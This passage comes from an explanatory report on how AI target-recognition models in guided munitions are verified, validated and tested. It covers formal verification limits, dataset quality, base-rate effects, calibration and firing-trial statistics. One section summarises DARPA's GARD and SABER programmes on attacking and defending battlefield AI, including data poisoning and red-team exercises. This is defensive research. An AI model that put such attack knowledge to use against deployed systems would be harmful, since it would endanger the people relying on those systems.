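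Katz and colleagues proved facts about the scores the networks give. They could state those facts exactly because distance, angle and speed have plain physical meanings. They did not prove that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other.

### What size of network is tractable now

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools every year since 2020. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 problem sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 problem sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. Earlier attempts at some of these questions took days or never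 finished.

These are results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on six of the sets. Parameters are the numbers fixed in training.

| Task | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, photograph classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
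| Indoor objects, camera moves slightly | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every question about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 61.5 per cent of those about transformers some 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, a newer type of network, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the organisers had removed the easy questions from the transformer set. Some of the VGG16 questions, by contrast, change only a single pixel of the image. For the traffic-sign networks, the tool proved none of the properties and found counterexamples to 80 per cent of them, so most of the failures were real faults in the networks rather than limits of the method.

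The permitted changes can be extremely small, such as a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees in the indoor-object set. A munition's seeker would move many times that much between one picture and the next. The winning team also proposed seven of the 24 sets in the main track. Its overall success rate of 94 per cent was therefore achieved on problems that researchers thought worth setting, and an assessor should not expect it for an arbitrary recognition model.

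*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to make a network easier to verify, in which engineers calculate bounds during training and adjust the weights to keep them tight. Training a network to tolerate larger changes in its input can make it less accurate. In one problem set, networks sort small colour photographs into ten classes. A network trained to tolerate brightness changes of 2 steps on a 255-step scale labelled 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.0 per cent. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A weapons programme that wanted guarantees against larger image changes might have to accept a recognition model that makes more mistakes.

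#### Can an assessor trust the verifier?

Verifiers are software and have faults too. In the 2026 main track, the organisers penalised the fourth-placed tool for 94 answers and the winner for one, although some penalties were for missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. On the transformer set, a low-ranked tool reported proofs of all 200 properties. The set's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed, a risk Ladner and colleagues also warn about.

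Another weakness is that many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists this mismatch among the known gaps. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and had no guarantee against the resulting errors. After the rounding error at Dhahran, an assessor has reason to ask which arithmetic a proof covers. A tool could also output its proof for a separate, simpler program to check, as Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017. The competition's organisers still treat this as a longer-term goal.

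### A learned controller together with its vehicle

All the questions so far concern one pass through a network, but a controller runs repeatedly. Its output moves the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position becomes part of the next input. Closed-loop verification analyzes the whole sequence. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes one approach, which is to unroll the loop for a limited time and calculate which positions the vehicle could reach.

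Loose bounds are a bigger problem here because the looseness accumulates at each step. Suppose a controller steers a vehicle towards a line, moving it half the remaining distance at each step. If the vehicle starts within 1 metre of the line, it will be within 0.5 metres after one step and 0.25 after two, and it will keep getting closer. Plain interval arithmetic treats the position and the correction as independent, so it gives bounds of 1.5 metres after one step, 2.25 after two and about 58 after ten.

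Another approach avoids unrolling. Researchers look for a quantity that falls at every step, as a rolling ball loses energy until it settles at the bottom of a bowl. If a verifier proves that the quantity falls everywhere within a suitably chosen region, a vehicle that starts there cannot leave. In VNN-COMP 2026, two tools settled all 80 questions of this kind about a simplified quadcopter, proving 68 and refuting 12. The network had only 275 parameters. The quadcopter's motion was also modelled by a small network, trained to approximate that of a real one, so the proofs cover only that approximation.

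With controllers this small, the vehicle can be harder to analyze than the network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that most of the looseness in its bounds came from the vehicle's equations. In one test with a 500-unit controller, only seven units could switch between on and off, while the other 493 stayed in one state. Controllers that steer by images take much more computation to check, and the image-based experiments in the same paper took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

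Closed-loop proofs could support a claim that the example munition's steering keeps it within a stated region, provided that the equations of flight are accurate and the navigation error stays within its limit. Only trials can test those conditions. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general point that engineers often prove facts about a model of a system, and that it is unclear how to verify that an autonomous system's own picture of its surroundings is correct.

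### An unchanged label can still be a false label

Local robustness is the property that researchers most often prove about image classifiers. It requires the network to give every picture within a small distance of a starting picture the same label as the starting picture. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines it this way, using the label the network gives the starting picture rather than the true one.

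Suppose the example munition's model labels a snow-covered harvester as an armoured vehicle. A verifier might prove that no change of one brightness step at any point of the picture alters that label. The proof would be valid, but the model would give the same wrong label to every picture changed in this way. In the extreme case, a model that labels everything as an armoured vehicle is robust for every picture and every size of change.

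Testers can avoid part of this problem by starting only from correctly labelled pictures, which is how the competition's certified figures are calculated. A proof then guarantees that the label is true throughout the neighbourhood, since a change of one brightness step cannot turn a picture of a tank into a picture of a tractor. But each neighbourhood is a tiny share of the possible pictures. For a grey picture of 64 by 64 points, about 10^1,954 pictures lie within one brightness step, out of 10^9,864 in all. Most of those are noise that no seeker will ever record, so the ratio exaggerates how little a proof covers. Still, a photograph of the same tank in February differs from the July one by far more than one step at nearly every point, so a proof about the July picture does not cover it.

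Robustness proofs are useful for security because they rule out attacks in which an enemy changes the label the software assigns to an image by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. The proofs don't cover the large changes made by netting, decoys and mud.

### Can proof reach further?

Some researchers attribute the narrowness to the available tools and languages rather than to the nature of images. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a project to widen the range of properties that engineers can specify, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues for a single language for both training and verifying a network. The competition's new specification format already allows properties that compare several inputs or several networks. With such a format, an engineer could require that a slightly larger image of the same vehicle never lowers the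 model's confidence, without having to define a tank.

The best case for verification uses an image generator, a network that produces pictures from a few chosen numbers. Researchers can attach a generator to the front of the network they want to check and state the property in terms of those numbers instead of pixel brightness. One benchmark set in the VNN-COMP competition does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Two numbers give the aircraft's position and heading, and two more vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 questions. Another set tests whether the distance a network estimates from a generated picture of a vehicle matches the distance used to generate it. The winner proved eight of those 21 properties and refuted 12.

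This can show that the model's answer is correct, not just that its label stays the same, because the correct answer is known from the number given to the generator. For the example munition, engineers could in principle ask for a proof that the model recognises a tank at every viewing angle and every depth of snow within stated limits.

Sceptics can answer that such a proof covers only the pictures the generator produces. If the generator has learned from summer photographs, its snow may look nothing like the snow in February. Proving that it produces everything the seeker will see would again require a mathematical definition that nobody has. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) raises the same difficulty by asking when an animal classifier is correct. Even *The CAISAR Platform* states that writing functional specifications for images is often impractical, if not impossible.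 *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scale and the limited range of expressible properties as open problems.

The sceptics have the better argument on clause 4, which allows strikes only on enemy armoured vehicles. Faster verifiers will not help because the requirement has no complete specification, and using a generator in place of the missing definition adds another learned component that needs validation. The supporters are right that partial properties are worth checking, mainly because doing so can expose faults. A confirmed counterexample shows a fault in the model or in the property, whereas a proof rules out one kind of failure under the stated conditions and does not establish whether the object in the picture is a tank.

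## How is a target-recognition model validated?

Nobody can prove that the example munition's recognition model tells tanks from harvesters, so assessors have to rely on measurement. Testers show the model pictures of objects whose identity they already know and count its errors. The resulting error rate applies only to objects and surroundings like those in the test. Most validation effort therefore goes into making the test resemble the battlefield and finding out how the model behaves where the two differ.

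### Stating the operating conditions

Validation starts with a list of the conditions in which the model has to work. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) gives several that affect radar target recognition: clutter around the target, objects that partly hide it, the sensor's viewing angle, "confuser" vehicles that resemble the target, and differences between individual vehicles of the same type. The list for a weapon would also include seasons, camouflage and countermeasures.

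The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the list for the example munition has three kinds of ground cover, day and night, four kinds of terrain, three viewing angles and three degrees of concealment. That makes 216 combinations, or 2,160 cases if the model must tell apart ten kinds of vehicle, and testers would want many pictures of each case. Few programmes could cover every case, but the list at least shows which ones have no pictures. An assessor can then demand more data for those cases or exclude them from the claim.

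Engineers can take much of the list from documents that Army programmes already produce. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* (Werner, Schumeg et al., 2024) describes research sponsored by the US Army's Armaments Center on how to judge data and models for weapons. It suggests starting from the weapon's mission profile and the plan for how soldiers will use it, then working out how the model could fail in each expected condition.

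### Collecting and labelling the pictures

Developers check their data for soundness and completeness, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force. Data is sound if each sample is a genuine example of what the sensor could record, and complete if the set includes every kind of sample that can affect safety. The example munition's summer library was sound but incomplete.

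Collecting labelled pictures of targets takes a lot of work. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public set of radar pictures of vehicles, assembled at China's National University of Defense Technology. It holds 194,324 pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone. Eight people spent six months collecting the pictures, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four more months annotating them. The team could hire vehicles and park them where it liked, but a weapons developer can't do that with an enemy's newest tank. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes a similar difficulty in getting pictures of Chinese and Russian surface-to-air missiles.

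Liu and colleagues labeled each vehicle using records of where it stood and ordinary photographs of the scene, so the labels did not depend on anyone's reading of the radar image. If an analyst labels the same image that the model will see, the model is scored against the analyst's mistakes. Liu and colleagues still could not label some vehicles because too much of them was hidden, so the dataset lacks some of the hardest cases. They also flew mostly at night, in dry weather and light wind.

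Even a low rate of labelling errors can exceed the error rate that testers want to measure. If 1 in 100 of the pictures labelled "civilian" shows an enemy tank, a perfect model will appear to mistake 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets.

Werner and colleagues borrow six measures of data quality from earlier research, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Consistent representation:** the same thing always has the same name, rather than "tank" in one record and "MBT" in another.
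- **Completeness:** few values are missing.
- **Feature accuracy:** the recorded values are close to the true ones.
- **Target accuracy:** the labels are correct. "Target" here means the answer that the model should give, not a military target.
- **Uniqueness:** the set contains few duplicates.
- **Class balance:** each class has a similar number of samples.

A programme could set a minimum score for each measure, but none of the six assesses how well the data cover the operating conditions. A library of well-labelled pictures taken only in summer could score 1 on all of them. Werner and colleagues also cite research showing that quality scores are not enough without examining how the data affect the model's performance on its task. Werner's later slides (2025) still list new methods for analysing and certifying training data among the Armaments Center's needs.

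### Keeping the test data independent

Developers normally use one set of pictures to train a model, another to tune it and a third to test it. A model can memorise its training pictures, so only its score on new ones is informative. But a drone circling a tank might record 30 pictures a second. If developers divide those pictures at random, nearly every test picture will have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the model can score well by remembering that tank in that field. Testers can avoid this by splitting the data by site, day and vehicle rather than by picture.

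A model can also score well on test data by learning the background instead of the target. MSTAR, a set of radar pictures that the US military collected in the 1990s, shows ten types of military vehicle, each in the centre of the picture and on grass. More than half of studies in the field still use it, Liu and colleagues report, and modern models score nearly 99 per cent. But most of the public pictures come from one location, and the background correlates with the type of vehicle, so a model can use the background to raise its score. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) had already pointed out weaknesses in the set in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*. One simple check is to blank out the vehicle in each picture and see whether the model still names the right type, which would show that it has learned the background.

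Repeated use makes a test set less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each right 90 per cent of the time, and tests them all on the same 1,000 pictures. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will typically score nearly 92 per cent by luck. A separate team should therefore keep the final test set sealed.

The Pentagon's Project Maven, which applies image recognition to surveillance video, used withheld test sets. One developer's evaluation system cut the time needed to assess a model from months to hours, according to the National Academies. Faster results help developers, but they also make it easier to reuse a test set so often that its results become unreliable. The National Academies add that such tools check a model's accuracy but do not yet assess the whole system around it.

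### What a claim of 99 per cent accuracy leaves out

Suppose the example munition's model accepts 95 per cent of valid targets and 1 per cent of other vehicles. In the marked area, 2 in every 100 vehicles are valid targets. For 10,000 vehicles, the results are:

- Of the 200 valid targets, the model accepts 190 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,800 other vehicles, it accepts 98 and rejects 9,702.

The model accepts 288 vehicles as targets, and 98 of them, or 34 per cent, are not targets. Its maker can still truthfully claim 99 per cent accuracy, because the model classifies 9,892 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. Nearly all of those correct answers are rejections of non-targets, and a model that rejected every vehicle would be 98 per cent accurate.

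The share of vehicles that are valid targets is called the base rate. Write p for the base rate, d for the share of valid targets the model accepts and f for the share of other vehicles it accepts. Then:

share of acceptances that are wrong = (1 − p)f ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

With d at 95 per cent and f at 1 per cent, the results depend on p as follows:

| Vehicles that are valid targets | Overall accuracy | Acceptances that are wrong |
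|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.0% | 1% |
| 20% | 98.2% | 4% |
| 2% | 98.9% | 34% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 91% |

As valid targets become rarer, accuracy rises slightly while the acceptances become much less reliable. In a test library with equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles, one acceptance in 100 would be wrong, but in the marked area it is one in three. The base rate can also fall during a battle. If earlier rounds have destroyed half of the valid targets, about half of the next acceptances will be wrong, and the model may add to these errors by mistaking burnt-out hulls for working tanks.

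The commander can raise the base rate by drawing the marked area tightly around a known formation. Engineers can make the model stricter, but they would have to cut f to about 0.1 per cent to bring wrong acceptances down to 5 per cent in the original area. A stricter model will probably miss more tanks, and testers would need a large trial to show that f is that low.

Accuracy also weights every error equally. Werner and colleagues propose a safety score that separately weights each of the four outcomes: right acceptance, wrong acceptance, right rejection and wrong rejection. An expert rates how serious each outcome's consequences are, then divides each rating by the sum of all four. To make the ratings less subjective, the expert can take them from the Pentagon's system-safety standard or from a programme's existing failure criteria.

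The choice of weights has a large effect on the score. One simple score is the weighted number of right answers divided by the weighted number of all answers. The model above scores 93 per cent with a weight of 0.7 on wrong acceptances and 0.1 on each of the other three outcomes, but 51 per cent with weights of 0.97 and 0.01. An assessor therefore needs to see the weights and the four underlying counts, as well as the mix of vehicles in the test.

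### Measuring each condition separately

A model can have a high average score and still hardly work in some conditions. For example, a model that is right 96 per cent of the time in open country and 3 per cent of the time in woodland will score 87 per cent on a test set in which one picture in ten shows woodland and the rest show open country.

Liu and colleagues measured how much such changes matter by having ten models classify vehicles into the 40 types. In the matched test, they split the pictures at random, with 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. In each of the other tests, the training and test pictures differed in one specified way. SARATR-X did best in the matched test.

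| Difference between training and test pictures | Training pictures | Best model (% right) | SARATR-X (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68,091 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 24,361 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Viewing angle: 15° below the horizontal in training, 30° to 60° in the test | 24,361 | 43.1 | 39.9 |
| Scene: open ground in training, city, factory and woodland in the test | 19,584 | 33.6 | 19.5 |
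| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 18,636 | 29.0 | 26.4 |

SARATR-X scored more than twice as high on the polarisation test as on the viewing-angle test, although both used the same number of training pictures, so smaller training sets do not explain the sharp drop in the lower rows. Larger changes also reduced accuracy. The best model on the viewing-angle test got 63.2 per cent right at 30 degrees, 45.1 per cent at 45 degrees and 21.3 per cent at 60 degrees. In woodland, SARATR-X got 2.7 per cent right, barely better than the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing among 40 types.

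The matched test was also a poor guide for choosing a model. HDANet performed best when the scene changed but came fifth in the matched test. An assessor who saw only the matched scores would have preferred a model that failed almost completely among trees.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger to a munition in one respect. The models had to name the exact type, but confusing two vans would do no harm if the munition rejected both. Engineers would also normally include woodland in the training pictures, as the matched test did, so the lower rows show how models behave outside their training conditions, not how well a broadly trained model would perform in woodland. However, the random split may inflate the matched score, since it can put pictures of the same vehicle at the same site in both sets.

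### Probing outside the stated conditions

A munition may meet conditions that nobody listed, so testers also need to know how it fails in them. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Engineers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Defense One reported.

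The result fits the radar findings on viewing angle, but it is much weaker evidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account does not show which change caused the failure. Simpson's figure is approximate, and the article does not give the number of pictures or the program's measured accuracy on the original sensor. Simpson blamed the choice of training data rather than the algorithm.

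Testers can also measure how the model performs as its input data gradually gets worse. Werner and colleagues describe procedures for degrading a data set in a controlled way to a chosen quality score. Testers can run the model on versions with different scores to see whether its performance declines slowly or drops sharply at some point.

Another of their methods searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model give a different answer. The average size of these changes is a robustness score, and a low score means slight disturbances can alter the answer. The team adapted the search to focus on pairs of classes that are especially dangerous to confuse. For the example munition, one such pair would be armoured ambulances and armoured troop carriers. Unlike a proof, a search can miss a smaller change that would also alter the answer.

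The team also used falsification, a search for situations in which a system breaks a safety rule, to test a neural network that drives a simulated car behind another car. One search found inputs that made the car turn when it should have gone straight, but those inputs could not occur when the simulation ran normally. Two more searches found manoeuvres by the leading car that made the following car hit it or leave the road.

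This was first-phase research, and the team tested no weapon. They demonstrated the robustness score on a model that classifies foliage cover, not on seeker images. The methods may suit munitions, but the published demonstrations do not establish that. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Ingram, DeBonis and colleagues, 2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, also describes the evaluation of learned models' credibility and vulnerabilities as a gap in current test practice.

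### Confidence and unfamiliar objects

The program's confidence worried Simpson most. It was right about a quarter of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The 90 percent in the article's headline was therefore the program's own estimate, not a measured accuracy.

Many recognition models attach a confidence figure to each answer. A model is calibrated if these figures match its accuracy, so that 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. Testers check this by grouping the answers by confidence and counting how many in each group are right. In Simpson's example, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 65 percentage points.

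Calibration matters if the munition uses the model's confidence to decide whether to attack. A rule to strike only above 95 per cent confidence gives little protection if the model is often wrong at that level. Good calibration is not enough, because a model can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish targets from other vehicles. For example, if 2 per cent of vehicles are valid targets, a model that gave every vehicle a 2 per cent probability of being a target would be perfectly calibrated.

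A model's calibration also depends on the base rate. In a test with equal numbers of valid targets and other vehicles, 99 per cent of the example model's acceptances are right, so 99 per cent is the correct confidence for an acceptance. In the marked area, where valid targets are rare, only 66 per cent are right, but the model will still output 99 per cent confidence unless engineers correct for the new base rate.

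A model trained on ten kinds of vehicle, with no "none of these" option, will assign one of those ten labels to any object, even an unfamiliar one. The National Academies consider it certain that models in service will encounter conditions missing from their training data. Engineers can add a detector that measures how far each picture lies from the training data and blocks the attack if the difference is too great.

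To validate such a detector, testers leave some kinds of object out of training, then count how many of those objects the detector flags and how many familiar targets it flags by mistake. The choice of objects matters, because a detector that easily flags a boat may still miss a harvester. Liu and colleagues call the ability to recognise or reject new classes essential in open environments, but their benchmark doesn't measure it. All seven of its test settings use the same types of vehicle for training and testing.

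### Do synthetic pictures predict real results?

Developers often use synthetic images when real ones are scarce. The National Academies describe four ways of testing driverless cars, ranging from fully real to fully simulated, and each has an equivalent for munitions. Testers can fly the real seeker over real vehicles, replay recorded images, add computer-generated vehicles to those recordings, or simulate the whole scene. Simulation gives testers more control over the conditions, but they also have to validate the simulator.

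Synthetic radar pictures can differ from real ones in ways that affect a model. Liu and colleagues report differences in the background, in how the vehicle reflects radar and in speckle, the grain that covers radar pictures. Researchers often simulate a partly hidden vehicle by setting part of the picture to zero, although real buildings cast radar shadows over a vehicle and real trees add their own reflections.

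To find out whether results on synthetic images predict results on real ones, testers need both kinds of image for some of the same conditions. They can make a synthetic twin of each real image, run the model on both, and compare the results pair by pair. Comparing totals is not enough, because the model could get 90 of 100 right in each set but make its errors on different pairs. The totals would then match even though the synthetic results predicted none of the ten real errors.

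A stronger check is to forecast the model's error rate before measuring it. Testers use synthetic pictures to estimate the error rate in light snow, record the estimate, and only then collect real pictures in light snow. If several such forecasts prove accurate, an assessor has some reason to believe one for deep snow, where no real pictures exist. The more a new condition differs from those already checked, the weaker that reason is. Using different simulators for training and testing also helps, since a model can score well on one simulator's pictures just by learning that simulator's peculiarities.

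### Testing against deliberate deception

An error rate measured on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of how a model will handle deliberate deception, and robustness proofs cover only very small changes to a picture. DARPA addressed the wider problem in a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged robustness by simple measures that might not be relevant to security.

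GARD's researchers produced a virtual testbed, a software toolbox, a set of test pictures and training material for people who evaluate defences. In March 2024, a DARPA official said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The article gives no success rates for the defences, so it is weak evidence that they would protect a weapon.

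Later research is less optimistic. *Position* (2025) argues that progress has been slow over the past decade, even on simple problems, partly because researchers often evaluate defences without enough rigour. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) finds that existing test sets, including GARD's, cover too few kinds of attack to judge a defence. In a more demanding test, the attackers would study the defence first, as the HACMS hackers did when they received the source code. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) recommends protecting the whole system with several layers instead of relying on a robust model.

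It is also unclear how well laboratory attacks work in the field. Researchers have mostly tested attacks under controlled conditions, according to DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a newer programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. DARPA concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Some attacks may fail because of distance, movement or dust. Others may do more harm than they did in the laboratory if an enemy combines them, which the programme's manager says nobody has fully explored.

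SABER is meant to create a red team that can attack autonomous ground and air systems in realistic exercises. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan with four stages, each with an experiment. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop techniques and tools for the programme. No SABER results are publicly known, so an assessor can ask for a red-team trial of the example munition but cannot yet compare its outcome with field results from the programme.

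## How many trials support a reliability claim, and do they still count after an update?

Claims about the complete weapon rest partly on test firings, and programmes can afford few of them. Suppose a programme fires 20 rounds of the example munition and all perform as specified. A munition that fails one time in seven would still produce this result in nearly 5 per cent of such test series.

### From clean firings to a failure rate

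Write p for the chance that any one firing fails. If the firings are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of n firings without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 clean firings the bound is 13.9 per cent. For larger numbers it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The true failure rate may be much lower, even zero, but 20 firings cannot establish that. Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean firings needed to support a claim:

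| Claimed failure rate, at most | Clean firings needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million, a figure that safety boards use for fuzes | about 3 million |

One failure in 20 firings raises the bound from 13.9 to about 21.6 per cent, and a plan that allows one failure needs 93 firings instead of 59 to support the 5 per cent claim. Programme staff therefore have a reason to argue about which firings count. If they exclude the failed firing as an invalid test, the other 19 give a bound of 14.6 per cent. An assessor should ask whether someone wrote down the definition of a failure before the first firing.

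Good weapons can also fail a test that allows no failures. A munition with a true failure rate of 2 per cent comfortably meets a requirement of no more than 5 per cent, but it has only a 30 per cent chance of getting through 59 firings without a failure.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applied similar reasoning to software such as aircraft flight controls. Its example requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to wait more than 114,000 years for the first failure with ten copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

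Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. It can still have a failure rate, even though software does not wear out, because the situations that trigger its faults arise unpredictably. In a test of the example munition's recognition model, the random element is therefore the scene rather than the round. All 20 rounds carry the same software, and firing them on one range in July does not sample the February snow in which the model fails.

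Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the improvement in reliability as engineers fix faults. In an experiment with a program called A1, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.08 per cent between the removal of the first fault and the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The other is to run several separately written versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. That works only if the versions fail independently, which experiments cannot confirm at such low failure rates.

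Their argument has an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A recognition model partly fits this exception because, at 100 scenes a second, it can process 3 million scenes in little more than eight hours. But testers also have to know the right answer for every scene. The largest public set of vehicle radar pictures, described earlier, has 194,324. A model that labelled all of them correctly would support a claim of about one error in 65,000 only if the pictures were independent trials, and pictures of the same vehicle at the same site are not independent.

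Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of the British government's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that programmes which merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For munitions, the two positions are compatible. A few hundred independent trials can support a claimed failure probability of 1 per cent, but a claim of one in a million needs other evidence, such as proofs about simple components.

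### How many rounds do real programmes fire?

Public trial counts for guided munitions are scattered. Defense Daily's *Lockheed, Raytheon’s F-Model Javelin Moves Into Initial Production With 2,100 Missile Order* gives one for an anti-tank missile, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JASSM Success* gives an unofficial one for a cruise missile. The fullest source is the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees operational tests and reports to Congress every year. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)* covers a glide bomb, and its *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* covers the AARGM-ER, which attacks air-defence radars.

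The count below for the Army's Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) adds three sets of firings. DOT&E's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)* lists the final eight qualification shots. *Successful Precision Strike Missile Increment 1 Limited User Test* (Ames, 2024) reports that the Army fired two more missiles in a user trial, and *Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series* (Ames, 2025) reports four in the main operational test.

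| Weapon and trials | Firings | Failures reported | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin F-model, before its first production order | 21 | none | 13.3% |
| JASSM, one test series | 16 | 1 | 26.4% |
| PrSM, December 2024 to September 2025 | 14 | full results classified | 19.3% at best |
| SDB II, releases from the F-35B, fiscal 2022 | 8 | none | 31.2% |
| AARGM-ER, fiscal 2025 | 3 | 2 | 98.3% |

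The bounds come from applying the formulas above to the published counts. They are not estimates of how often these weapons fail. The Javelin's makers called its qualification tests successful, and engineers had evidence beyond the flights. But 21 flights without a failure cannot alone rule out a failure rate at which about 280 of the 2,100 missiles in that first order would fail. For PrSM, DOT&E urged the Army to pay for more missiles so that it could complete reliability testing "with statistical confidence".

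The AARGM-ER's test record shows that a few firings give only a rough estimate of reliability. Defense Daily's *AARGM-ER Finishes Fourth Flight Test* reports four successful live firings earlier in development. In fiscal 2025, one firing of three succeeded, and range-safety staff terminated one of the other two missiles after release. Those three results are consistent with any failure rate from about 14 to 98 per cent. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and Northrop Grumman Conduct New AARGM-ER Live-Fire Test* (2026) reports that the Navy fired another missile on 12 January 2026 to test navigation without GPS, but one more firing would change that range only slightly.

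Combat use sometimes adds to the number of trials. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. DOT&E then took the weapon off its oversight list because the bombs had guided accurately and worked as intended, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. Fourteen drops without a failure give an upper bound of 19.3 per cent on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. But all 14 were part of a single operation against a few similar targets, so they are weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in other conditions.

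All of these counts are for complete weapons, and none separates a recognition model's errors from other failures. They may also become harder to check. In 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website, citing operational security, although the files were still online on 17 August, according to the watchdog group POGO.

### Getting more evidence from few firings

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that live testing of every combat scenario "is simply not feasible". Programmes therefore combine live firings with cheaper evidence, and each method of combining them depends on an assumption that may not hold.

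In a captive-carry flight, an aircraft carries the munition past targets without releasing it, while the seeker and its software run. DOT&E reported that the SDB II programme completed 20 rounds of these flights, with more than 2,260 runs at targets and over 483 hours of seeker operation without a failure. If every run was an independent trial, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.13 per cent. But runs in the same round may share terrain, weather and equipment. If each round succeeded or failed as a whole, there were only 20 trials and the bound rises to 13.9 per cent.

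The true figure is probably somewhere in between. A rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per round and r is the correlation between results in the same round. With 113 runs per round and a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,260 runs are equivalent to about 185 independent trials, and the bound is 1.6 per cent. A seeker that operates without failure does not necessarily pick the right target, and captive flights do not test release, free flight or fuzing. Captive flights are still a cheap way to find faults, and DOT&E recommended more of them for the AARGM-ER before the Navy resumed firing.

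A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects the munition's real computer to a simulator, which supplies sensor signals and changes them in response to the computer's steering commands. Testers could use one to expose the restarting search clock, but they would have to assume that the artificial signals match those of real flight, including their timing and noise. Repeating one scenario 1,000 times adds little, because the software may give the same answer each time.

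#### When can a simulation replace firings?

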